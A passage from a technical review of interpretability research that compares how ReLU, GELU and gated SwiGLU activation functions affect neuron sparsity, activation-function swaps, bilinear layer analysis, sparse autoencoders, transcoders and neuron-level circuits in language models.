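| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions the original percentage. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token (7.8%), but they also kept all of another expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

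Another objection is that neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. Each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. No one has run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

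These results qualify the claim about sparsity but do not refute the claim about meaning. A prediction that needs 286,000 neurons is hard to explain in full even if each neuron has a clear function. The reply did not test Cammarata's 90% figure; doing so would require people or models to label the neurons.

### Gating, scale or better tools?

The older, lower scores came from ungated models. Anthropic's one-layer model used ReLU, and OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL, which uses GELU. The newer models, Qwen3 and Llama, use SwiGLU, which is gated. Gating could therefore explain the change in scores, but so could the newer models' larger size or better methods in 2026.

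Gating could plausibly make each of a neuron's poles more specific, because detecting a concept with two read vectors lets the neuron respond to a smaller part of the space. But a gated neuron has two strong poles where a ReLU neuron has one, which gives it more room for unrelated functions.

Gating also makes a layer look sparser before it has learned anything, because a product of two varying numbers has more extreme values than either number alone. Suppose all pre-activations are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. If we square the activation values and add them up, the strongest 7.8% of neurons account for the following share of the total:

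| Function | Share from the strongest 7.8% |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 57% |
| GELU | 63% |
| SwiGLU | 79% |

Removing the other 92.2% would thus take away 43% of this total in a random ReLU layer but only 21% in a random SwiGLU layer. Some of the sparsity in gated models probably comes from this difference. Trained models are far from random, so the calculation doesn't show how much, but sparsity scores for gated and ReLU models do need different baselines.

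Oskin's measure of selectivity gives little evidence that gating is the main cause. In the ten gated models tested, between 23% and 40% of neurons were selective, compared with 22% in GPT-2 and 38% in Oskin's own ungated GELU model. But the measure counts only positive responses, so it may miss half of what gated neurons do.

The same data give little support to scale as an explanation. The three Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, score 29%, 31% and 32% in order of size, and the two Llama-3.2 models score 40% and 39%. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size, with coarser concepts in the smaller ones. The test on 23 models does show that scale affects the share of neurons needed, but all four dense families use gated units, so the test can't separate the effects of scale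 and gating in the comparison with older models.

The evidence that better tools help is more direct, because it comes from changing the method on the same model. Including the sign raised the success rate of Oskin's edits in Llama-3.2 1B from 52% to 96%. The "John" neuron seemed to cover two unrelated topics, but examining its output linked both to one name. In both cases, a method suited to ReLU had made a gated neuron look more confusing than it was.

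This doesn't show whether GPT-2's neurons would also look clear with the newer methods. Running the 2026 tests on GPT-2 and OPT would be a good start. If their neurons were nearly as clean as Qwen's, gating could not be the main reason Qwen's are clean. A large gap would justify training two models that differ only in their feed-forward units.

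## What happens when the activation function of a trained model is swapped?

Swapping the activation function of a trained language model can do a lot of damage at first, but further training repairs most of it. If a model kept working with no further training, little of its mechanism could depend on the exact shape of the function. Recovery through training is weaker evidence that the original mechanism doesn't depend on that shape, because training can build new mechanisms as well as adjust old ones.

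### Swapping without further training

Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, replaced ReLU in trained image classifiers with a smoother function and left the other layers' weights alone. Their function is the average of a SiLU and a softplus, both with adjustable sharpness:

f(x) = ½·x·σ(βx/(1 − β)) + ½·(1 − β)·ln(1 + e^(x/(1 − β)))

As β approaches 1, f approaches ReLU. Hu and Balestriero tried values of β from 0.5 upwards in steps of 0.01 and kept the best one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the ResNet-18 network's accuracy rose from 69.76% to 69.84% at β = 0.94.

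That hardly tests the inference, since at β = 0.94 the function differs from ReLU by at most 0.021. Hu and Balestriero also chose β on the test set. For ResNet-18 networks trained and tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs), no smoother function beat ReLU. Much softer functions did beat ReLU in some transfer tests. For example, a network trained on MNIST classified CIFAR-10 with 47.7% accuracy at β = 0.51, compared with 45.0% for ReLU. But these tests trained a new linear classifier on top of the network, which could adapt to the softer function's changes.

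Hu and Balestriero average SiLU and softplus because SiLU alone lowers a neuron's typical output and softplus alone raises it. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0.40 for ReLU, 0.28 for GELU and 0.21 for SiLU. These shifts can add up over thousands of neurons and many layers. A model could therefore fail after a swap even though its neurons still detect the same things.

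Language models can be very sensitive to small changes in their activation function. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained gated models that chose at random between SiLU and ReLU whenever the gate's pre-activation was negative. In one version, the gate always used ReLU for positive pre-activations, so switching it entirely to ReLU removed only the negative gate values, which were at most 0.28 in size and had been present half the time. The loss still rose from 2.145 to 2.507 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 1.999 to 2.889 in a 3-billion-parameter one. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that small negative values can matter for grammar, but the shift in the average gate value might explain some of the increase.

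### Swapping and then training further

In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced the GELU in Falcon 7B and the activation function in Llama 7B's gates with ReLU. They wanted to make the models faster, since a computer can skip neurons whose value is exactly zero. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) converted three gated models, including Llama 2, to ReLU and added a penalty that pushed more values to zero. Lomeli and colleagues switched their models to ReLU for the last 5% of training. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) removed the SiLU from TinyLlama, a gated model, to make it bilinear.

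| Model | Change | Training after the change began | Original function | New function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | GELU to ReLU | 30 billion tokens | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | SiLU gate to ReLU gate | 30 billion tokens | 68.4% | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | SiLU gate to ReLU gate, with penalty | tens of billions of tokens | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | SiLU gate to ReLU gate, with penalty | tens of billions of tokens | 44.1% | 44.9% |
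| Lomeli and colleagues, 1.5B | Random mix to ReLU gate | 2.4 billion tokens | loss 2.143 | loss 2.144 |
| Lomeli and colleagues, 3B | Random mix to ReLU gate | 4 billion tokens | loss 1.995 | loss 1.994 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | SiLU gate to bilinear | 0.4 billion tokens | control | loss about 0.05 above control |

The percentages are average benchmark scores and can be compared only within a study. The two rows for Lomeli and colleagues come from a version of their models that used SiLU for positive pre-activations. Switching that version to ReLU without the final training gave losses of 2.530 and 2.753.

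The averages combine uneven changes across tasks. Falcon lost more than five points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's final word, but lost nothing on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the further training itself may have caused part of the loss. They also trained versions of Llama with SiLU, GELU and ReLU gates, and all three scored about 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

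An earlier ReLU conversion of Llama 2 7B, which Song and colleagues include for comparison, shows more clearly that a conversion can change scores on individual tests while barely changing the average. The average fell only from 38.0% to 37.6%, but the score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 13.0% to 5.8% and reading comprehension rose from 61.9% to 70.5%. Song and colleagues' own conversion kept most of the mathematics score, at 12.1%. However, their training data included instructions with answers, which may have raised some scores and hidden damage from the swap.

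Lomeli and colleagues' results suggest that converted models keep some benefit from their earlier training. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a loss of 2.144 after switching to ReLU, compared with 2.161 for a model trained with ReLU throughout. The gap was larger at 3 billion parameters, 1.994 against 2.043. The benefit depended on the random mix. When they pretrained with SiLU alone and then switched to ReLU, the loss spiked and recovered quickly, but the final model was no better than one trained with ReLU throughout.

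### Removing the gate's nonlinearity

Pearce and colleagues changed the function's shape more, but gradually. They wrote the gate as g·σ(kg), which is SiLU at k = 1, and lowered k steadily to 0 over 120 million tokens. At k = 0 the gate is g/2, so the neuron computes g·u/2. They then trained the model for another 280 million tokens. They also trained a control model on the same 400 million tokens with its SiLU intact, which separates the effect of the swap from that of the new training data.

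The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than the control's, or roughly 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used about 0.013% as much text as TinyLlama's original training, which took 3 trillion tokens. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule and expect a better one to reduce the gap.

Bilinear layers are useful to researchers because their weights can be analysed exactly without running the model on any text. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that these layers sometimes lag behind SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency, and proposes a different gate meant to close the gap while keeping the weights interpretable.

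### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

The analysis starts from an output direction r that a researcher wants to explain, such as the direction that makes "good" more likely as the next word. Each neuron has a gate vector w, a linear input vector v and a write vector c.

1. Calculate how strongly each neuron writes in the chosen direction, r·c.
2. A neuron contributes (r·c)(w·x)(v·x) for an input x. Form the matrix (r·c)wvᵀ for each neuron and add these matrices to get Q. The layer's output in direction r is then xᵀQx.
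3. Average Q with its transpose to make it symmetric. This leaves the output unchanged, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number.
4. Find the eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of the symmetric matrix and their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The output equals λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + ….

Each eigenvector is an input pattern, and its eigenvalue is the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have no cross-terms between them, so their effects add up.

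Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 after a negation such as "not". The second, x₂, is 1 if the context favours a word like "bad" and −1 if it favours a word like "good". One neuron with w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and r·c = 1 computes x₁x₂. The only nonzero entry in its matrix is a 1 in the top right corner. Making the matrix symmetric puts ½ in both off-diagonal entries. The symmetric matrix has eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue ½, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −½.

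| Input | Effect of (0.71, 0.71) | Effect of (0.71, −0.71) | Change in "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): negation only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1): "bad" expected | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1): negation, "bad" expected | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1): negation, "good" expected | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two patterns cancel unless a negation and an expected sentiment are both present, in which case the layer reverses the sentiment. Each term contains a square, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its opposite, and (−1, −1) also gives 1.

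The same matrix could come from two neurons, one computing (x₁ + x₂)²/4 and the other −(x₁ − x₂)²/4. The eigenvectors therefore describe the layer's computation regardless of how it is split across neurons. With SiLU, that description is no longer exact, because any matrix Q gives the same value for an input and its opposite, while SiLU(x₁)·x₂ is 0.73 for (1, 1) and 0.27 for (−1, −1).

Pearce and colleagues found a larger version of this negation circuit in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. They took the output direction from a sparse autoencoder feature. The matrix for that direction had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors approximated the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. They call the example cherry-picked, but in models with up to 335 million parameters, two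 eigenvectors reached a correlation above 0.75 for most features. However, the result depended on how long they trained the autoencoders. Training up to 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the usual measures of quality hardly changed.

The method also passed a test with a known answer. In a public challenge, a network classified handwritten digits by whether they resembled a hidden target image or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and its main eigenvector revealed the target. The method could not have solved the original challenge, because the network there was not bilinear.

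All of these analyses used models that were bilinear from the start. Pearce and colleagues report only the loss for the converted TinyLlama, so it is unclear whether a converted model's eigenvectors are as easy to interpret, or whether we can learn anything from them about the original model.

### Approximating a layer without replacing it

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) observes that bilinear layers impose a multilinear structure on the model. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) instead leave the trained layer unchanged and calculate the linear or quadratic function that best approximates it. Eigenvectors can then describe the quadratic approximation, as they do a bilinear layer.

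The method assumes that the layer's inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, so each pre-activation is also normally distributed. The averages needed for the least-squares fit then reduce to integrals over one variable. These integrals have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU. The method also covers gated units.

For one neuron, the best linear coefficient is the average slope of the activation function. ReLU has slope 0 on half of a standard normal distribution and slope 1 on the other half, which gives 0.5. The full quadratic approximations for standard normal pre-activations are:

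| Function | Best quadratic approximation | Variation explained by a linear fit | Variation explained by the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x² | 73% | 97% |
| GELU | 0.07 + 0.50x + 0.21x² | 72% | 98% |
| SiLU | 0.03 + 0.50x + 0.18x² | 80% | 99.5% |

The approximations of the three functions differ mostly in the constant term, so an explanation based on the linear and quadratic terms would be almost the same for neurons with identical weights, whichever function they used. This makes the approximation a promising way to compare models before and after a swap.

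Belrose and Rigg fitted a quadratic to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise MNIST digits. The quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on synthetic images that imitated the dataset. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products of pixels, too many to fit exactly for realistic inputs, so Belrose and Rigg started from the exact solution for simpler inputs and finished the fit by gradient descent.

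To check whether the original network used what the approximation had found, they also extracted ten directions in image space from the linear approximation and removed them from the test images. Removing four directions brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, though people could still recognise the digits. This is good causal evidence for the linear part of the approximation, but it doesn't test the quadratic part.

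Language models could be much harder to approximate, and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. A quadratic approximation is least accurate at extreme values. At a pre-activation of 5, the one for ReLU gives 7.7 instead of 5, and at −5 it gives 2.7 instead of 0. Such values are rare in a normal distribution, so they barely affect the variance explained. But Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence in a gated model came from its extreme values, which are also the values researchers usually try to describe.

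### Did the old mechanisms survive?

The amount of further training matters when judging whether a converted model still uses its old mechanisms. Mirzadeh and colleagues used 30 billion tokens, which is only 3% of Llama's original training but about 64% of what Lomeli and colleagues used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch. Song and colleagues needed 89 billion tokens for their penalised version of Llama 2 7B to match simpler conversions. That is more than Lomeli and colleagues used to train their 3-billion-parameter model, and enough text for a model to learn many mechanisms anew.

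TinyLlama's conversion is better evidence of reuse, since 400 million tokens are very few for rebuilding a language model. Even so, some neurons must have changed or lost their role, because a mechanism that relied on a closed gate to keep a neuron's value near zero could not work unchanged. For example, if g = −3 and u = 3, a SwiGLU neuron's value is −0.43, but after the conversion the same inputs would give −4.5.

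Song and colleagues' results show that models with similar scores can have quite different levels of activity. About 33% of activation values were nonzero in the earlier ReLU conversion of Llama 2 7B, compared with 11% in their version. Training with ReLU alone did not make the values sparser over time, but adding the penalty did. The training data also differed, but whatever the cause, a typical prediction in the sparser model can't rely on all the neurons that were active in the other model.

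Mirzadeh and colleagues come closest to examining a network's internals before and after a swap. They compared pre-activations and found that the overall distribution barely changed during the further training, which they take as a possible sign that the network's behaviour had not changed. This suggests that training did not drastically adjust the neurons' typical inputs, but the distribution would also stay exactly the same if two neurons exchanged roles.

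None of these studies compared individual neurons, features or circuits before and after the swap. This should be easier than comparing separately trained models, because both versions start from the same weights and each neuron has an obvious counterpart. Researchers could check whether a neuron still responds to the same texts, whether its write vector still promotes the same tokens, and whether removing it damages the same predictions. They would also need a control like Pearce and colleagues', since further training can change neurons without any swap. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes a tensor-based measure of similarity for interpretability research, which might help compare whole layers.

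A stricter experiment would freeze the directions of the read and write vectors after the swap and train only a scale and a constant for each neuron. If the model recovered, the shift in average outputs would be a likely cause of the initial damage. If it recovered only after the directions were trained too, the old mechanisms probably depended more on the function's shape.

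## Do features and circuits found in language models depend on the activation function?

Circuits made of attention heads depend least on the activation function, because they can exist in models that don't have one. Researchers have found features and circuits that involve feed-forward layers in both GELU and gated models, but this evidence is harder to interpret, because the tools used to find them have their own activation functions and the existing models being compared differ in many other ways.

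### Circuits made of attention heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head predicts "Lovelace". As Venkatesh (2026) explains in *Architecture, Not Scale*, this usually takes two heads:

1. A previous-token head moves information forward by one position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it.
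2. At the second "Ada", the induction head looks for a position with that record and copies the token it finds there.

Both attention heads in an induction circuit only compare and move vectors. Their main nonlinearity is the softmax that sets the attention weights, which is the same whether the feed-forward layers use ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU. Researchers first explained induction heads in small models with attention but no feed-forward layers, so the circuit can't be an artefact of ReLU.

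Models with different activation functions can use repetition to predict the next token. Venkatesh gave random sequences containing a repeated token to three Pythia models, which use GELU, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use SwiGLU. All except the smallest Pythia model did this, and removing attention heads destroyed the ability.

In a full language model, attention heads also read the output of earlier feed-forward layers from the residual stream. A head that responds to a property those layers compute could therefore depend indirectly on their activation function. This possibility matters less for copying a repeated token than for a task such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift.

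### The same method on a ReLU and a GELU model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a one-layer attention-only model can be analysed without breaking its hidden activations into features, but that adding a single ReLU layer makes this impossible. They first hoped to avoid the problem by training models with very sparse activations, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

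They explain this with a small example. Suppose four inputs are equally likely, each has a different correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one input, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾·ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The usual training objective for language models can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron, and an activation function that forces sparsity doesn't remove that incentive.

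Bricken and colleagues turned instead to a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations x as a sum of learned directions d_i:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), and x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here W, b and c are learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values f_i, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers studied a model with 512 ReLU neurons, and the autoencoder they examined most closely had 4,096 features. They concluded that the typical feature was interpretable, even though many of the neurons weren't.

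Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) repeated Anthropic's dictionary learning experiment on a one-layer GELU model with 2,048 neurons and reported that the main results held up. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 92% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, while replacing them with their averages kept 25%. Six of the first eight features he examined seemed interpretable, including one for phrases such as "and I" that made "'ll" more likely as the next token.

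The sample of eight features is small and excludes the roughly 60% of features that were almost never active and made no apparent sense. Bricken and colleagues had far fewer such features. GELU could explain the difference, but Nanda also used a simpler method for resetting inactive features and reported a bug in the training code. The two models also differed in width and training data. The replication is decent evidence that the method works on a GELU model, but it can't show whether GELU changes the features.

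About 92% of the more active features were spread over many neurons, and only 4% consisted mostly of one neuron. But the features' weights were much more concentrated on particular neurons than they would be after a random rotation. So the neuron axes are still special in a GELU network, as expected from Elhage and colleagues' symmetry argument.

### The tool has its own activation function

Both autoencoders used ReLU, so their features would have been non-negative whatever function the model used. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show how the common choices of function build in this assumption. Suppose an autoencoder feature has pre-activation v, and we want a value z ≥ 0 that stays close to v but is cheap. We choose z to minimise ½(z − v)² plus a cost:

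- If the cost is λz, the best choice is ReLU(v − λ).
- If any nonzero z costs λ, the best choice is to keep v when it is at least √(2λ) and otherwise output zero. This function is JumpReLU.
- If there is no cost but only k features may be nonzero, the best choice is to keep the k largest positive values. This function is TopK.

Without the condition z ≥ 0, the last rule becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. The four functions treat the same pre-activations differently:

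| Function | Output for (2, 0.6, −1.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0.6, 0, 0.3) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | (2, 0, −1.8, 0) |

Finding sparse, non-negative features in both a ReLU model and a SwiGLU model is therefore weak evidence that the two models represent information the same way. The evidence is stronger if the features are also interpretable and reconstruct the activations well, since the tool doesn't guarantee either.

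Non-negative features can still describe negative neuron values, because the learned directions can have negative entries. But each pair of opposites requires two such features instead of one, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. With AbsTopK, Zhu and colleagues found a single feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

In tests on two GELU models and two gated ones, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU did. When features were used to make the gated models safer, AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher on a safety test than the better of the other two. This modest gain doesn't settle whether "man" and "woman" are one feature or two. Researchers now often make the opposite choice for gated neurons and count the positive and negative sides separately.

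In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether an autoencoder's activation function affects which features it finds, by training autoencoders with different functions on the same data. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a cluster that no flat boundary separates from the others. On artificial two-dimensional clusters, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1, the maximum, for a cluster that could be separated this way, but at most 0.5 for one that couldn't. F1 is high when a feature activates on most of a cluster's points and few others.

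TopK had a different weakness, which is that it uses the same number of features, k, for every input. Some of the artificial concepts varied along 6 dimensions and others along as many as 126, and TopK explained 80% of a concept's variation only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. A new design by Hindupur and colleagues, which uses distances instead of flat boundaries, avoided both problems on these data.

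Similar differences appeared in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in an image model, but large language models were not tested. Still, the comparisons show that changing only the interpretability tool's activation function can change which concepts appear. If one team uses JumpReLU on a ReLU model and another uses TopK on a SwiGLU model, a difference in their features could come from the tool's activation function or the model's.

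### Transcoders on gated models

A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing activations. It is in effect a wider and sparser feed-forward layer that can replace the original. The transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replace each gated layer of Qwen3 with 163,840 ReLU units. A circuit traced through them is therefore a circuit in a ReLU network that imitates a SwiGLU network, and the ReLU network can approximate the original's outputs well without using the same mechanism.

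Interpretability scores are similar for gated and ungated models. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Half of the texts activated the feature, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Feed-forward layers | Autoencoder features | Transcoder features |
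|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | GELU | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | GELU | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SwiGLU | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GeGLU | 75.8% | 79.6% |

The transcoders in the table also have a direct linear path from input to output. They beat the autoencoders on every model, and the choice of tool matters more than the choice of model. All the tools used TopK with 32 active features, which makes them easier to compare, but the larger models also had larger dictionaries (sets of learned features).

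A high score shows that we can describe when a feature is active, but not that the original layer uses that feature. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this with a model built so that the true components of each feed-forward layer are known. Average cosine similarity to the true output directions was about 53% higher for a transcoder than for an autoencoder. But each of these layers outputs a sparse sum of vectors, as a transcoder does, so the components of a standard SwiGLU layer could be harder to recover.

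Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked this in ordinary gated models by comparing the features of 13 public transcoders with the models' own neurons. A gated neuron has two read vectors, so they first had to work out which single direction it detects. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the neuron's value is approximately

g·u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)².

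A neuron takes large positive values when the input lies along the sum of its two read vectors, and large negative values when the input lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They counted a transcoder feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron.

In late layers, these neuron features accounted for at least about half of all feature activity. Their share was much lower in early layers, where it was close to zero for Gemma 3 4B. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, it rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. So much of what these tools find in late layers is the gated network's own neurons, split by sign. This is good evidence that a method with a non-negative activation function can recover real structure from a gated model.

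The other features are less reliable than the neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points, about 90% of the neuron features reappeared. I calculate from their counts that only about 9% of the other features reappeared in the smallest dictionary, and about 1% in the largest. The other features also matched less closely how the original layer responds to small changes in its input.

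Some of these other features may still describe something useful. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never were. Transcoders also reproduced the layer's output more accurately than a small set of the strongest neurons. But once the researchers added a trained linear correction to the neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. Some of the transcoders' extra accuracy may therefore be in details that hardly affect the model's predictions.

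The contrast with Nanda's GELU model, where only 4% of features consisted mostly of one neuron, is not strong evidence that gating aligns features with neurons, because the GELU model had a single layer and the experiments used different tools and definitions of a match.

### Circuits that include neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model. In one task, the model continues phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a plural verb ("have") instead of a singular one ("has"). They ranked neurons by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. If m is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, the circuit's faithfulness is

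(m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also checked the reverse, that removing the circuit destroys the model's preference for the right verb.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The counts of 100 and 200 include a neuron once for each token position where the circuit uses it.

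Finding circuits this small depended on two choices of method. The first was to measure activations inside the feed-forward layer rather than at its output. Circuits made of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger, probably because the activation function makes the neuron axes special but not the axes of the residual stream.

The other choice that affected the comparison was the method for estimating influence. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages slopes along a path between two activation values, neurons looked somewhat less sparse than autoencoder features. The difference disappeared with RelP, which needs only one pass and handles the gate explicitly. RelP holds the logistic factor in SiLU, the attention weights and the normalisation factors fixed, then multiplies each input by the resulting slope.

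For a gated neuron, this would count the output twice. With g = 2 and u = 3, it would credit both g and u with the neuron's full output of 5.28. RelP halves both, giving each input 2.64, whereas Golden's frozen maps assign everything to u. An even split keeps the total correct but is still a convention, and it is unnecessary for a ReLU neuron, which has only one input to credit.

Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but they also use gated layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that the switch to gated layers may have let models represent more features without losing sparsity. They didn't test an ungated model, so their results don't confirm this or show that a GELU model would use a circuit of the same size.

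They also reproduced a circuit that Anthropic researchers had used transcoders to find in Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama used neurons related to Dallas, Texas, state capitals and Austin. Changing most of these groups of neurons altered the answer as expected. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The circuits match across two models and two methods, but Anthropic hasn't published Claude's activation function, so we don't know whether they also match across activation functions.

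Arora and colleagues found Llama neurons for each of the ten digits that influence the answer to an addition problem only when the sum ends in that digit. They found no such neurons for remainders after dividing by 3, 7 or 9. This periodic behaviour resembles that of the small modular addition networks. The neurons could be the last step of a similar method, in which waves of several frequencies add up to a peak at one answer, but they did not look for the waves.

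### Why comparing model families is not enough

Venkatesh's study shows how hard it is to attribute a difference between model families to one design choice. Besides induction, it tested factual recall and a task that requires identifying who received something in a sentence. The table shows how many attention heads Venkatesh had to remove to cause 80% of the possible damage:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
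|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the recipient | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the smaller circuits in Qwen2.5 to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value matrices, whereas each head in Pythia has its own. But Pythia also uses GELU and Qwen2.5 uses SwiGLU, so the results are equally consistent with the claim that gating makes circuits smaller. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. The factual recall prompts also differed in format between the two families.

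The activation function and the type of attention both differ between Pythia and Qwen2.5, so testing more sizes from these two families would not separate their effects. A model such as Llama 2 7B, which combines SwiGLU with ordinary attention, would be more useful. If its circuits were as spread out as Pythia's, gating alone could not explain the small circuits in Qwen2.5.

The method of counting heads may also exaggerate the contrast. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of key and value matrices, and Venkatesh notes that disabling one set disrupts all seven. If every removal in the table works this way, the six removals for induction could affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B.
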